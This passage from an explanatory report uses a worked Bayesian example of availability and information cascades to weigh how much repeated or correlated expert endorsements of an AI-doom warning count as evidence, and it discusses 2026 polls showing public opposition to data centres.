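The scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein define an "availability cascade" as a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. Lichtenberg points out that the original claim may be true or false. He also describes the related "information cascade", in which people stop relying on their own judgment because so many others seem to agree. An accident, such as which well-known account shares a post first, can decide which of two similar warnings spreads.

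Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a warning is true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Three experts then endorse it, and each is twice as likely to do so if it is true as if it is false. If they judged it independently, the odds double three times, to 8 to 9, or about 47%. If the second and third copied the first, the reader has learned only one expert's opinion, and the odds should rise to 2 to 9, or about 18%. People who would have shared the warning whether or not it was true add no evidence, however many of them there are.

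By this reasoning, the enormous audience for Coxon's post was not evidence that AI will kill everyone. The agreement of Hubinger, Marks and Benton was some evidence, because they work on the problem, but they also work for the same company and probably read many of the same papers. Repetition is not a reason to dismiss the danger either, because people would also repeat a true warning.

The public's worries in 2026 did not depend on the community's terms. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 64% of respondents said that rapidly building data centres was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov poll both found that at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area, more than opposed a nuclear plant. These questions used everyday language, so the polls did not measure how many people could explain "alignment" or "frontier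 AI". A pollster could measure this by asking people to choose the right definition from a list, and could then compare the level of concern among those who knew the terms and those who didn't. If those who knew the terms were no more worried than the rest, the vocabulary would be an unlikely cause of the concern.
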